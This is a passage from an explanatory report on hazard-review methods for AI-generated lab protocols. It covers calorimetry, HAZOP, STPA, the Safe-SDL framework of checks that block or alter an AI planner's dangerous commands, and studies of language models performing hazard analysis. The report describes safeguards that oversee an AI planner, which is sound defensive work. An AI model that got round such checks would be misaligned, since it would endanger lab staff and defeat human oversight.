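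Screening calorimetry is the cheaper kind and needs only a small sample. The usual technique is differential scanning calorimetry, which measures how much heat a sample releases and at what temperature. The CSB cites a rule from the Center for Chemical Process Safety that a material is generally stable if it begins to release heat at least 100 °C above the highest temperature it could reach when something goes wrong. If a process normally runs at 60 °C but could reach 90 °C after a cooling failure, the material should not begin to release heat below 190 °C.

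If a material fails this test, the next step is adiabatic calorimetry, which keeps heat losses as small as possible. This imitates a large batch, where heat has trouble escaping. One important result is the adiabatic temperature rise, meaning how much hotter the material would get if it kept all its heat:

temperature rise = heat released per gram ÷ heat needed to warm one gram by 1 °C

At the time of the study, New Jersey was considering regulating substances that release 100 calories per gram. Many organic liquids need about half a calorie to warm one gram by 1 °C, so 100 calories per gram would heat them by about 200 °C, which would take most solvents far past their boiling points.

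Calorimetry results need expert interpretation, because the sample size, the container material and the heating rate can all affect them. The temperature at which heat release is reported to begin is only the lowest at which the instrument detected it. Someone also has to make the first sample of a new compound before there are any test results for it.

### Why the CSB urged companies to use them

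The CSB found ratings of single chemicals inadequate, so it recommended that US workplace safety regulators require companies to consult several sources, including the literature, computer tools, test data and incident reports. It also wanted process hazard analyses to cover how much heat and gas a reaction could produce and how quickly, the effects of contaminants, and the rate at which workers add materials.

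These recommendations address a weakness of what-if analysis and HAZOP. The CSB warned that without enough test data, a team may be unable to tell how severe an uncontrolled reaction would be after a power failure. A team can use reactivity tools and tests to carry out the review of possible reactions that was deferred in the hotplate table.

Five of the nine companies in the CSB's survey considered computer tools "not valuable", and only two used the Worksheet. The survey didn't ask whether the others had tried them, so this is weak evidence of how well the tools work. Companies relied more on testing, and one that the CSB visited had a database of over 60,000 results. Companies generally didn't share such data, partly because they worried about liability and trade secrets. Most of it would presumably be missing from the training data of an AI model trained on public text.

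These methods are useful for AI-generated protocols mainly because their results come from a database, a calculation or an experiment, not from the model that wrote the protocol. The Worksheet may therefore flag an incompatibility that the model missed. But the reviewer has to enter the right substances, including any that the model left off the protocol's list of materials.

### Checks between an AI planner and the equipment

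In a self-driving laboratory, there may be nobody at the bench to notice a dangerous instruction. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) explains that commands to such a laboratory need a higher standard of reliability than written text does, because a wrong command can damage equipment, waste scarce materials or put people in danger.

*Safe-SDL* (February 2026), a paper by researchers in China, proposes automatic checks between the AI planner and the machines. Its central concern is the "Syntax-to-Safety Gap", its term for the problem that a command can be written correctly, so that the equipment accepts it, and still be dangerous to carry out. The paper proposes three main safeguards.

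The first is a formal set of operating limits called an operational design domain, a term from self-driving cars. Engineers describe the laboratory's state as a list of numbers, including temperatures, pressures, robot positions and chemical stocks. They write each limit as an inequality, and the state is acceptable only if it satisfies every inequality. The limits can also cover which chemicals are compatible and which steps must come before others.

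The second safeguard, a control barrier function, acts while the equipment is running. It measures how far the system is from a limit and restricts how fast it can approach. In the simplest case, with a maximum temperature T_max, the rule is:

rate of temperature rise ≤ γ × (T_max − T)

Here T is the current temperature and γ is a constant that engineers choose. Suppose the limit is 80 °C and γ is 0.1 per minute. The temperature may then rise by up to 2 °C per minute at 60 °C, by up to 0.5 °C per minute at 75 °C, and not at all at 80 °C. If the AI planner's command would break the rule, the controller replaces it with the closest command that wouldn't; otherwise, it leaves the command unchanged.

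The third safeguard is a fixed sequence for each operation, which the paper calls CRUTD:

1. Create: the AI planner requests a change.
2. Read: the system reserves the equipment and records its current state.
3. Undergo: a computer simulation of the laboratory, or digital twin, carries out the change.
4. Test: the system compares the whole simulated run, and not just its end point, with the limits.
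5. Do: if the run passes, the equipment carries out the change while sensors monitor it.
6. Confirm: the system checks that the result matches the plan.

In the paper's example, an AI planner proposes adding all of a catalyst at once. The simulation predicts that the temperature will spike to 300 °C, so the system rejects the command and prompts the planner to slow the addition. The planner proposes adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes, which the system accepts. A HAZOP team might have found the same problem by combining "more" with "rate of addition", but it would have needed calculations or test data to predict the temperature.

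#### What Safe-SDL argues and what it tested

*Safe-SDL* includes no new experiment testing whether its framework prevents accidents. Its validation section draws on other people's benchmarks and systems. It cites AI models' poor results on Zhou and colleagues' LabSafety Bench as evidence that laboratories need independent checks, but those results don't show that the framework's own checks solve the problem.

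The argument for independent checks depends only partly on those scores. If an AI planner gave a dangerous command just once in 10,000 reactions, it would still give three or four in a project the size of OpenAI's with Ginkgo Bioworks, which ran 36,000 reactions.

The paper calls the catalyst case a documented intervention, but it describes the case in a schematic timeline and doesn't name the reaction. It proposes several useful measures, including incidents per hour of operation and how often the system blocks a safe command, but reports no results for any of them. It is labeled version 1.0 and says later versions will include results from real deployments.

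The mathematical guarantee that a control barrier function will keep a system within its limits also holds only if the equations describe the equipment well enough, the sensors report its true state, and the heating or cooling is powerful enough to make the correction. New reactions are often the ones researchers would most like a self-driving laboratory to explore, but the paper acknowledges that they may need more cautious limits until someone has measured how they behave.

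#### Related work on automated laboratories

*Safe-SDL* is more a design for safeguards than a hazard analysis in the STPA sense, because it doesn't go through a laboratory's commands one by one and ask how each could become dangerous. It says there is little systematic work on safety limits for self-driving laboratories, and it draws partly on designs for narrower problems. Osprey requires a person to approve the AI system's plan before any hardware moves. Safe-ROS, a 2025 design for robots in general, uses mathematical checks to prove that a small piece of safety software will, for example, stop a robot in time when it detects an obstacle.

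The mammography analysis treats a robot and the people around it as one system. A self-driving laboratory also combines robots and people, because staff still load reagents, clear blockages and empty the waste. An analyst could represent the AI planner, the scheduling software, the robots and the staff as controllers in one STPA diagram. The diagram would also have to show when one controller can override another, for example whether a technician can stop a robot by opening its cabinet door.

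### Hazards missing from the model

All these methods will miss a hazard that is missing from the model. *Engineering a Safer World* points out that every model leaves things out, and that the person who builds it mostly decides what to leave out.

Leveson and Thomas say that their four types of unsafe control action are provably complete. Even if they are, an analyst can still miss a command, controller or hazard, because the types cover only the ways in which a given command can be unsafe. Thomas's reactor table, for example, covers the computer's commands to the valves but not the operator's commands to start and stop the process. Similarly, the Worksheet can't flag a substance that nobody entered, and a digital twin can't predict a reaction that its equations leave out.

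*Safe-SDL* describes an AI-directed synthesis that made both the intended product and an unexpected by-product of the same mass. The instrument identified molecules by mass and couldn't tell the two apart, so the system had the wrong information about what was in the flask. It continued to the next steps and produced a complex mixture. The harm was mainly scientific, but a safety check that relied on the same information would have checked the wrong chemical. The solution was to add a second kind of measurement.

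Supporters of model-based review can argue that building the model exposes assumptions that a protocol leaves unstated. Leveson and Thomas say that just drawing a control structure can make flaws obvious, such as a controller that lacks the feedback it needs to choose a safe command. Their method also lets analysts check the list of hazards they made in the first step. If they find an important unsafe control action that doesn't lead to any hazard on the list, the list is probably missing one.

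Preparing instructions for a robot can similarly reveal details missing from the original protocol, because someone has to write every detail down. A person can follow the instruction to "maintain sterile technique" because they have learned what it involves. As *Safe-SDL* points out, a robot needs separate instructions for cleaning surfaces, managing airflow and handling tools. Even moving a small volume of liquid from one vessel to another becomes a series of movements in a set order, with limits on speed and position.

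This reply is convincing for gaps in control but less so for gaps in chemical knowledge. The diagram has a place for each command and its feedback, so a missing one is easy to see. A control structure could have prompted someone at the Hawaii laboratory to ask who checked the gas mixture and what limits they used, but it would not have shown them that the mixture could explode.

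## How much each kind of review catches

Supporters of HAZOP can explain why it should find hazards that a checklist misses, and supporters of STPA why it should find some that a HAZOP misses, but there are fewer measurements of what each method catches. Some of the evidence comes from accidents at plants that had already done a hazard analysis, and some from trials in which separate teams reviewed the same system. None of the trials described here involved a laboratory protocol, so their results are only a rough guide to how well the methods would work on one.

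### Accidents that followed a review

US regulators have required hazard analyses for some processes involving highly hazardous chemicals since the early 1990s. In *Oversights and Omissions in Process Hazard Analyses*, Kaszniak (2009) used investigations by the Chemical Safety Board (CSB), where Kaszniak worked, to illustrate how such analyses go wrong. Kaszniak wrote in the journal version a year later that companies that skipped or misapplied the methods left hazards "undetected or unappreciated".

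A review team that never thought of a hazard needs better prompts, such as guide words. A team that listed the hazard but thought it minor needs test data, or a member who knows how bad such an accident can be.

A review can also find a hazard and still not prevent the accident. After a fatal explosion at a Williams plant, the CSB found that the company had not effectively completed a recommendation from an earlier hazard analysis to protect the reboiler (a vessel that heats and boils liquid) that later ruptured, according to ISHN's *A dozen years of PSM failures led to fatal plant explosion, fire*. The company had also not analysed the work operators were doing that day. A study that counted only the hazards a review found would score the earlier analysis as a success.

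Cases like these show how reviews fail but not how often, because the CSB investigates only accidents.

### What practitioners think reviews miss

Miller and Lakhani (2025), in *PHAs*, an article in *Chemical Engineering Progress*, list ten common "misses" in process hazard analyses. In condensed form, they are:

1. Ending the description of an accident at "potential overpressurization"
2. Overlooking where a pressure-relief device discharges
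3. Failing to document fire scenarios
4. Failing to consider every kind of leak
5. Failing to document previous incidents
6. Leaving out records of changes to the process
7. Poor hazard identification
8. Too few kinds of expertise on the team
9. Poor records in general
10. Failing to follow up recommendations, or rejecting them improperly

Both authors work for a consultancy, and the list is their professional judgement. They don't say how many analyses had each fault.

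About half of the list is about what happens after someone notices a hazard. For example, Miller and Lakhani say that teams routinely discuss previous incidents but often leave them out of the written record. A laboratory could easily do the same with an AI-generated protocol. If two people discuss a missing quantity limit but nobody adds it to the text, it will still be missing for the next person who uses the protocol.

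The first miss involves vague wording. "Potential overpressurization" can describe a vessel at 1.3 times its maximum allowable pressure, which may bulge or survive intact, or one at 3.5 times that pressure, which is almost certain to fail catastrophically. A protocol that warns only that a reaction "may get hot" has the same problem.

Miller and Lakhani criticise teams for dismissing any accident that needs two independent failures at once, which they class as poor hazard identification. They recommend assuming that the bad outcome has happened and asking how people would detect it and limit the harm. For example, even if nobody can think of a reason for a compressor to vibrate badly enough to cause a leak, the team can still decide to install a vibration sensor and a gas detector. This approach seems useful for a new experiment, where reviewers may know which outcome they fear but not what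 could cause it.

Tew and Bridges (2017) say in *Recipe for a Complete Process Hazard Analysis* that most analyses address less than 10% of the hazards during start-up, shutdown and maintenance on running equipment, and less than about 30% of the hazards from damage such as corrosion and vibration. They also say that more than 80% of analyses don't comply with current interpretations by US workplace safety regulators.

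Tew and Bridges drew these figures from thousands of analyses that staff at their consultancy performed or managed, but the figures are still estimates. Calculating the share of hazards that an analysis addressed requires knowing the total, and for that they presumably used the hazards that their own step-by-step method finds. Their firm also has a commercial interest in more thorough reviews.

Even if the true figure were 30% rather than 10%, it would be a problem for laboratories. The usual industrial approach concentrates on steady operation, which laboratory protocols hardly have, so a team that copied it would focus its review on very little of the protocol.

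### Trials on the same system

Five studies offer a more direct comparison, because separate analysts searched the same system for hazards.

In two of these studies, both teams used much the same method. *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) compared two contractors competing to supply equipment for a military vehicle to the UK Ministry of Defence. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) followed up two hospital teams that had analysed how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics. Both hospital teams used failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which is closely related to deviation-based review.

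The other three studies compared different methods. *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) applied them to a service for patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) applied them to a system that brakes a car to avoid a collision. *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System* (Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues, 2023) applied them to a design for driverless carriers that share a port's roads with people and trucks.

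| System | Methods | Hazards or failures found | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military equipment | Mainly HAZOP with checklists, by both teams | 40 and 41 | 35 |
| Hospital antibiotics | FMEA, by both teams | 50 and 50 | 17 |
| Warfarin service | Structured what-if analysis; FMEA adapted for healthcare | 61 and 72 | 16 or 17 fully, 11 to 14 partly |
| Car braking | FMEA; STPA | 21 and 22 | 13 |
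| Port carriers | HAZOP; STPA | Not compared by number | Mostly similar |

The warfarin row has ranges because one broad risk on one list could match two narrower risks on the other.

### Whether two teams find the same hazards

The two defence contractors agreed well, sharing 35 of the 46 different hazards they found. The hospital teams shared only 17 of 83.

The contractors and the hospital teams worked in very different circumstances. Both contractors had dedicated safety engineers, who worked from the same requirements and safety standard. One contractor's engineers spent 344 hours and the other's 350 on three early safety tasks, including the first list of hazards. The hospital teams had 14 health professionals in total, out of 70 the researchers had invited. A research group reviewing its own protocol would probably be more like the hospital teams.

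Halfway through the project, even the contractors' lists had only 22 of 56 hazards in common, not counting those from optional features that the ministry later dropped. The overlap was greater in the second comparison. The lists may have converged as the work matured, but a different auditor made that comparison, which could account for part of the change.

An auditor has to decide when two descriptions refer to the same hazard. One contractor listed "human error", while the other listed inadequate training, a stressful working environment and inadequate technical publications as separate hazards. In the warfarin study, two researchers independently matched the lists and reached only moderate agreement before discussing their decisions. Some of the apparent disagreement between teams may therefore be about wording.

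But some of the difference between the contractors' lists is real. Only one contractor listed excessive vibration, and only one listed inadequate ventilation. Caseley and colleagues call such hazards obvious, but they take the omissions as a sign of how difficult the job is rather than a reason to criticise the teams. Ventilation is also one of the first precautions a chemist would expect in a protocol.

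Caseley and colleagues also summarise earlier experiments by Suokas. Different analysts using HAZOP found all the same hazards in only one of three experiments. Agreement fell as low as 50% when Suokas included the events and standing conditions that could lead to an accident. More experience didn't always help, and in one case the most experienced person found the fewest hazards.

#### Agreement on how serious a hazard is

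Two teams that find the same hazard may still disagree about how severe it is. The contractors gave the same severity to 23 of their 35 shared hazards. For two hazards, one contractor chose "negligible" and the other "catastrophic". The ratings often differed for a good reason, such as one design containing more toxic materials, so the disagreement doesn't only reflect poor judgement.

The scores also vary within teams. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, a study of lung radiotherapy, staff separately scored 34 possible failures on ten-point scales. For half of the failures, at least one type of score varied by more than five points. The staff then met to agree on the scores.

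FMEA teams usually multiply scores for severity, probability and difficulty of detection, which can magnify a small disagreement. In an example from Shebl and colleagues, raising severity from 3 to 4 when the other scores are both 8 increases the product by 64, from 192 to 256. Raising severity from 8 to 9 when the other scores are 3 and 8 adds only 24.

In the trial closest to chemical work, seven expert teams assessed the risks of an ammonia storage plant (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002, *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*). The teams had the same documents and agreed on common assumptions, but those that ranked accidents using probabilities could still reach completely different conclusions from those that did not. The teams using probabilities largely agreed with each other on the ranking, although they differed widely on how often they expected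 each accident to happen.

### Whether the choice of method matters

The warfarin trial shows how hard it is to separate the effect of the method from the effect of the people using it. Potts and colleagues ran both workshops on the same day with the same leaders and gave both groups the same diagram of the clinic's tasks. Each group had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. But the two groups were made up of different people, and the hospital antibiotic study suggests that two groups can produce very different lists even when they use the same method.

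The structured what-if workshop took two hours. The FMEA workshop took six, including lunch, and identified only 11 more risks, although its participants also had to rate each risk and decide which ones needed further analysis. The extra time may still have been worthwhile. Of the 12 risks that the FMEA group rated highest and selected for further analysis, seven had no match on the what-if list and the other five had only partial matches.

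A laboratory could decide to use the longer method. Or it could ask a second group to do another short review, since each group found many risks that the other missed. The trial didn't test which would work better.

Leveson and Thomas, who support STPA, say that in every comparison with older methods, including HAZOP, STPA found all the accident scenarios the older methods found and many more. The car-braking trial doesn't fit this claim well, because its FMEA list had eight hazards missing from the STPA list. The STPA list had nine missing from the FMEA list, and Sulaman and colleagues concluded that the two methods gave similar results.

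Leveson and Thomas could reply that the trial tested one analyst, who had at most five years' experience in the field, and that it counted hazards, not the scenarios that lead to them. Both points are reasonable, but they make the original claim harder to test, since a critic can dismiss a poor HAZOP or FMEA in the same way.

In the port trial, STPA and HAZOP likewise produced mostly similar scenarios. Three researchers did the STPA and two did the HAZOP, in a similar amount of time. The teams had exchanged some ideas at the start while defining the system. Heikkilä and colleagues think the results were similar because analysts using either method ask similar questions about commands that are missing, late or out of order. They saw two advantages in STPA. It can reveal a design that is dangerous when it works as intended, and it makes the analyst state the circumstances in which a command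 is unsafe. These are the researchers' impressions from using the methods.

*A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* is more favourable to STPA, rating it above functional hazard analysis, which examines how each function of a system could fail, for systems that rely heavily on software. That could be relevant to a self-driving laboratory, but less so to a student carrying out a protocol by hand.

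### Hazards that every team missed

In the warfarin trial, neither group mentioned hygiene or needle injuries, although the clinics took blood samples. Both groups also largely missed communication problems between the clinics and other health services, which earlier investigations had identified as a major danger. The task diagram covered only work under the service's direct control. Potts and colleagues therefore think their initial definition of the task strongly affected what the groups found.

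An AI-generated protocol can limit a review in the same way. Two teams that start from its list of steps share its gaps, so using different methods would protect less than it appears to.

The hospital antibiotic teams had a similar gap. Over three years, staff at the hospitals reported 22 relevant incidents, and the teams had anticipated the type of failure in 13 of them. Seven of the other nine involved doses that staff failed to give, the most common type in the incident records. Both teams had gone through the process in detail, but neither had listed this omission. Applying the HAZOP guide word "no" to "give the dose" would have raised it immediately, though a team still has to apply the word to the right step.

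### Why nobody can measure completeness

To measure what share of all hazards a review found, researchers would need a complete list of hazards, which they could only get from another review. If two supposedly comprehensive reviews produce very different lists, at least one is incomplete, but even identical lists could be missing the same hazard.

Researchers can estimate the total with capture-recapture, a method that biologists use to count animals. They catch and tag some animals, release them, and see how many in the next catch have tags. For hazards, the formula is:

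estimated total = hazards found by team 1 × hazards found by team 2 ÷ hazards found by both

In an example from Caseley and colleagues, one team finds 20 hazards, another finds 30, and 15 are on both lists. The second team found three-quarters of the first team's hazards. If it also found three-quarters of all the hazards, there would be 40 in total.

For the military equipment, the formula gives about 47 hazards, only one more than the contractors had found between them. Potts and colleagues used a slightly different formula for the warfarin service and estimated 190 risks in total. The two lists together contained roughly 110 distinct risks, which would leave about 80 that neither group noticed.

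This method assumes that the teams worked independently and that all hazards are equally easy to find. If both teams find the obvious hazards and miss the obscure ones, their lists will overlap heavily and the estimate will be too low. Strict matching raises the estimate, because counting two descriptions of one hazard as separate hazards reduces the overlap.

Accident records offer an independent but incomplete check on hazard reviews. Caseley and colleagues point out that some hazards may not cause an accident before a system goes out of service. Suokas found that HAZOP identified 71% of the hazards in accident reports, and 89% of the hazards found during the experiment that were of the kind HAZOP is designed to find.

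A researcher can compare reviews fairly by measuring how many hazards each one finds from a fixed reference list. A review that scores 100% may still have missed hazards that the researcher didn't think to include.

### Which methods experts recommend for research

With so little evidence from trials, laboratories have to rely partly on expert advice, and the advice conflicts. The industry chart that the Chemical Safety Board included in its Texas Tech report covers seven methods. For research and development, it recommends three:

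- What-if analysis
- Preliminary hazard analysis, an early and broad search for the main hazards
- Relative ranking, which compares the hazards of different options or areas to decide which need most attention

It does not recommend safety reviews, checklists, HAZOP, or even what-if analysis combined with a checklist, but the American Chemical Society offers research laboratories both checklists and HAZOP-style questions.

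The chart's recommendations make sense for a completely new process, which may be too unfamiliar for a checklist and too unsettled for a HAZOP. But much laboratory work consists of familiar operations, such as heating a solvent, and a checklist can cover the usual precautions for those even when the experiment as a whole is new.

The recommended methods also depend on how the reviewer classifies the work. The chart recommends all seven methods for modifications. If an AI model suggests a variant of a procedure the laboratory already uses, a reviewer could reasonably call it a modification and use a HAZOP or a checklist. What-if analysis is the only method the chart recommends for every activity it lists, so it is a sensible default when the classification is unclear.

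The chart comes from guidelines for industry, while the American Chemical Society chose its tools partly for ease of use. Ease of use is a weak reason to think the tools find more hazards, but it matters because a method can't find any if people don't use it. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* describes a six-month trial in hospital care for children and adolescents, in which staff proposed 19 topics for review and completed eight. Lack of time prevented seven of the other 11 reviews.

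The table below compares the three families. Its repeatability entries are the least certain, because these trials provide figures only for deviation-based reviews and the closely related FMEA.

| | Checklist review | Deviation-based review | Model-based review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input it needs | A list suited to the work | The steps, the intention of each, and people who know the chemistry and equipment | A control diagram, or chemical data, calculations and test results |
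| What it finds best | Familiar precautions that people forget | Skipped, mistimed or excessive steps, and loss of power, cooling or stirring | Missing feedback and unsafe plans (control models); incompatible chemicals and dangerous heat release (chemical models) |
| What it tends to miss | Hazards that aren't on the list, especially unusual combinations | Steps missing from the protocol, dangers in the intended plan, and reactions that the team doesn't know about | Anything missing from the model, including physical layout and chemistry in most control diagrams |
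| Cost | Usually the lowest | Two hours for the what-if workshop on the warfarin service; several hundred hours for a university HAZOP with dozens of revisions | Similar to HAZOP in the port trial; quick for a chemical database, but calorimetry needs samples, equipment and experts |
| Repeatability | Probably good for yes-or-no questions, in the American Chemical Society's judgement | Two teams shared 35 of 46 hazards in the defence project, but 17 of 83 failures in the hospital FMEA | Unknown for control models; a chemical database gives the same answer if reviewers enter the same substances |

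## Language models as hazard analysts

An AI model can write protocols faster than people can analyse them, so a laboratory may want to use a language model for the review too. In *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation*, a 2026 workshop abstract, Liang and Sin describe a system at the Technical University of Denmark that produces about 200 HAZOP worksheet rows in 20 minutes. They want engineers to spend less time writing and more time reviewing. But at one minute per row, reviewing 200 rows would still take more than three hours.

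Most research on AI hazard analysis concerns chemical plants, vehicles and other engineered systems, not laboratory protocols.

### How a language model does a HAZOP

Jamieson, in *AI's Journey to Becoming the Best Process Safety Engineer in the Room*, describes how the Scottish consultancy Salus Technical built an early tool, HAZOP.AI, in five days. The user typed in the equipment, operating conditions, chemicals and location for one part of a plant. The software then took the model through a series of simple prompts:

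1. List the equipment.
2. Summarise the chemicals.
3. Find relevant accidents in a database of past incidents, earlier HAZOPs and good practice.
4. Identify the causes of each accident.
5. Suggest questions that could help prevent a similar one.

The tool checked the accuracy of each step separately. It returned a list of past incidents, a set of questions for the meeting and a partly completed HAZOP table. Better prompts greatly improved the results, but the model still sometimes produced failures that weren't credible or conclusions that the information didn't support.

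Developers use several prompts because a single request to "list hazards" works badly. According to Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, the answers are often inconsistently structured, hard to trace to the information supplied, and hard to review. Its own tool uses fixed output formats and includes points where an engineer checks the work.

The worksheet usually has columns for deviations, causes, consequences, safeguards and recommendations.

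Users of HAZOP.AI complained most about having to type in every piece of equipment. Newer models can read a plant diagram directly, but they need instructions for dividing it into parts. The European Process Safety Centre's instructions include centring each part on a major piece of equipment and grouping pipes that share a purpose and operating conditions. A laboratory protocol is already text, so typing is less of an obstacle.

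*Evaluation of AI-assisted HAZOP Software Tools* (Elhosary, Moselhi and Bucur, 2024) reviews 18 products, only two of which used AI. The other 16 offered templates or libraries of standard causes and guide words. The developers of Salus's AI product had stopped work on it. The other AI product relied on fixed rules and explicit models of equipment, and cost at least $5,000 a month.

*AI-assisted HAZOP*, a paper by Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, investigated whether better prompting could produce a credible analysis of a portable water production system. The researchers divided the task into several prompts, gave the model worked examples and had it reason in steps. Experts on the system then reviewed the output for coverage, accuracy and usefulness. Coverage is probably the hardest of these to judge, because omissions are hard to see.

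### Four models and one plant diagram

In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini the same plant diagram and prompt. Each model produced worksheets dozens of pages long, which the researchers compared with a worksheet prepared by experts.

All four models scored above 86% on F1, a measure of similarity to the experts' worksheet. All were very cheap, and Llama cost the least at about 1.1 cents per worksheet. Gemini produced the most material, averaging 34.3 accident scenarios per worksheet and 1.79 safeguards per deviation.

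However, only 19% to 37% of the scenarios were valid in meaning. Even at 37%, a worksheet with 34 scenarios would have about 13 valid ones. Someone would have to separate them from the other 21, and that person's time would cost far more than the worksheet.

The safeguards were also mostly procedures, such as instructions and checks. This would be a serious weakness in a protocol reviewer, because a protocol is already a list of instructions.

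GPT-4o and the other models in the study are now old, and newer ones may produce more valid scenarios. The difference between the two results would still matter, because reporting only the similarity score would have made the worksheets look very good.

### What an F1 score measures

F1 combines precision, the share of the model's answers that match the reference, with recall, the share of the reference that the model found. Suppose an expert lists 20 hazards and a model lists 25, of which 15 match:

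precision = 15 ÷ 25 = 60%

recall = 15 ÷ 20 = 75%

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 67%

A model can't get a high F1 score just by listing everything. If it listed 200 hazards, including all 20 of the expert's, its recall would be 100%, but its precision would be 10% and its F1 only 18%. The formula gives precision and recall equal weight, though in a safety review omitting a hazard is usually worse than listing an unnecessary one.

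The score also depends on what counts as a match. When researchers use F1 to compare texts, they often match words or short fragments, not whole hazards. Consider these two sentences:

- Loss of cooling water causes the reactor temperature to rise.
- Loss of cooling water causes the reactor temperature to fall.

Nine of the ten words match, so a simple word-based F1 would be 90%, even though the second sentence reverses the danger. HAZOP worksheets repeat the same vocabulary, so high similarity is easy to achieve.

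### When the reference is incomplete

Counting whole hazards would solve the wording problem, but the expert worksheet used as the reference may still omit hazards. Park, Rogers and Pasman (2018), in *Is HAZOP a Reliable Tool?*, note that catastrophic accidents still happen after teams have reviewed possible scenarios. If the worksheet omits a hazard, a model is not penalized for omitting it too, but its precision score falls if it finds the hazard.

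Raeisdanaei and colleagues asked a model which hazards could lead to which losses in examples from the *STPA Handbook*. For a radiation therapy system, the model found every link in the handbook, but half of the links it proposed were not in the handbook, so its F1 score was 66.7%. The researchers checked the extra links and concluded that several were correct, including one from unnecessary radiation exposure of a non-patient to physical injury of a patient or non-patient.

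Human teams would get very different F1 scores if researchers marked one team's list against another's. The two hospital teams that each listed 50 failures and shared 17 would score 34%, while the defence contractors would score 86%. It is therefore hard to know what score a model should aim for, or whether a low score means it did badly.

More reference worksheets would help, but Liang and Sin say that few industrial HAZOPs are available for this purpose. Instead, they compare models and workflows with each other and ask experts to assess the results. Laboratories probably have even fewer references, since many have never done a HAZOP.

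### A larger test on cars

The car industry has a much larger set of expert answers. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,000 cases from industrial safety projects. In every case, the car produces drive force that the driver didn't intend, but the road, weather, speed and people nearby vary. Two safety engineers checked each case. The researchers tested nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on describing the hazard and rating the risk.

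Some models were almost perfect at identifying who was in danger. They did far worse at explaining how the malfunction would lead to an accident in the particular situation, with a best score of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Wu and colleagues found that leaving out critical details of the scenario was a major cause of errors. In a laboratory, a model might similarly describe the dangers of carbon monoxide correctly but ignore that the person using it is new and works alone.

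The models were also poor at rating risk. The best F1 score for the overall safety class, averaged across the classes, was 0.261. Asking the models to write out their reasoning first often made these ratings worse. It increased the share of safety-relevant cases that they wrongly put in the lowest class, which requires no special safety measures, from 15% to 41%. Longer reasoning can make an analysis look more careful, but these results suggest that it is not a reliable sign of quality.

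### Language models and STPA

STPA seems well suited to automation because it applies the same four types of unsafe control action to every command, but the first results were discouraging. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT to analyze an emergency braking system and a system for managing electricity demand, and concluded that ChatGPT might be too unreliable without human intervention. *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and Sujan, 2025) also found weaknesses when ChatGPT and Gemini worked alone.

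Raeisdanaei and colleagues got better results by giving the model more of the analysis in advance. People defined the losses and hazards and drew the control structure for an aircraft's wheel brakes. GPT-4o received the diagram as an image, along with the lists and some examples, and produced 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. Annotators familiar with STPA sorted them as follows:

| | Correct and useful | Correct but useless | Incorrect |
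|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe control actions | 39 | 6 | 5 |
| Loss scenarios | 49 | 1 | 0 |

The annotators may have been generous. The list of hazards in the prompt included some from systems unrelated to the aircraft's brakes, and 22 of the loss scenarios were about these hazards. One was a communication error that stops a satellite from collecting scientific data. The annotators labelled all 22 correct and useful. The researchers argue that a scenario can be valid without involving a command in the diagram. They also acknowledge that the study was small and that the handbook may have been in the model's training data.

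These figures cover only what the model wrote. Nobody counted the unsafe control actions it missed, so the 78% success rate is closer to precision than to recall.

#### Applying STPA to the tool itself

A tool that analyses hazards can also contribute to an accident, for example by citing a safety standard that doesn't exist. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, therefore applied STPA to AI-assisted analysis tools, including their own. They treated the language model, the checking software and the engineer as controllers, along with the software that compares several models and decides when to release a report. The hazards they list are:

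- The tool doesn't log a request to the language model.
- It attributes two parts of the work to different model versions without telling anyone.
- The rules that govern the model change between runs.
- The comparison software reports total disagreement only because the models use different identifiers.
- Someone emails a report while it still contains unresolved errors.
- Someone tampers with the description of the system and so steers the analysis.

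Each hazard led to a safeguard in the software. For instance, the tool blocks PDF and email reports that contain errors unless the engineer gives a written reason for overriding the block.

Most of this list is about keeping a trustworthy record, which wouldn't reveal a missed hazard. To catch missed hazards, the tool relies more on its structure. It creates a blank for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe control action, and the model must either fill the blank or explain why that combination doesn't apply. But the model also proposes the control structure, and if it leaves out a controller, the tool creates no blanks for that controller.

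The number of unsafe control actions produced depended heavily on the model. On the same three systems (emergency braking, a medical infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing), Claude Sonnet 4 produced an average of 183 per system and GPT-4o produced 45. The longer lists may contain more repetition, but the two models' analyses were probably not equally thorough.

### Blind spots shared by writer and reviewer

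Suppose a model leaves a fume hood out of a protocol, and a laboratory asks the same model to review it. Whether the model catches the omission may depend on why it made it. If the model had learned the precaution but was asked only for the steps, a direct question about ventilation could prompt it to mention the hood. If it had never learned that two reagents react, a second prompt probably wouldn't help, and a similar model might have the same gap.

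Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues that even a mediocre AI reviewer can make a laboratory much safer. The paper responds to Zhou and colleagues, who considered models unsafe for tasks such as experimental design partly because of their scores on identifying hazards. If a researcher misses 20% of hazards and an AI model misses 30%, Radpour calculates that both will miss only 6%:

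0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06

This assumes that their mistakes are independent. Radpour acknowledges that the benefit shrinks when people defer to the AI, but argues that a language model doesn't get tired or used to a danger, so its mistakes should be largely unrelated to a person's lapses of attention. That is a reasonable argument for pairing a person with a model, but a much weaker one for pairing two models trained on similar text.

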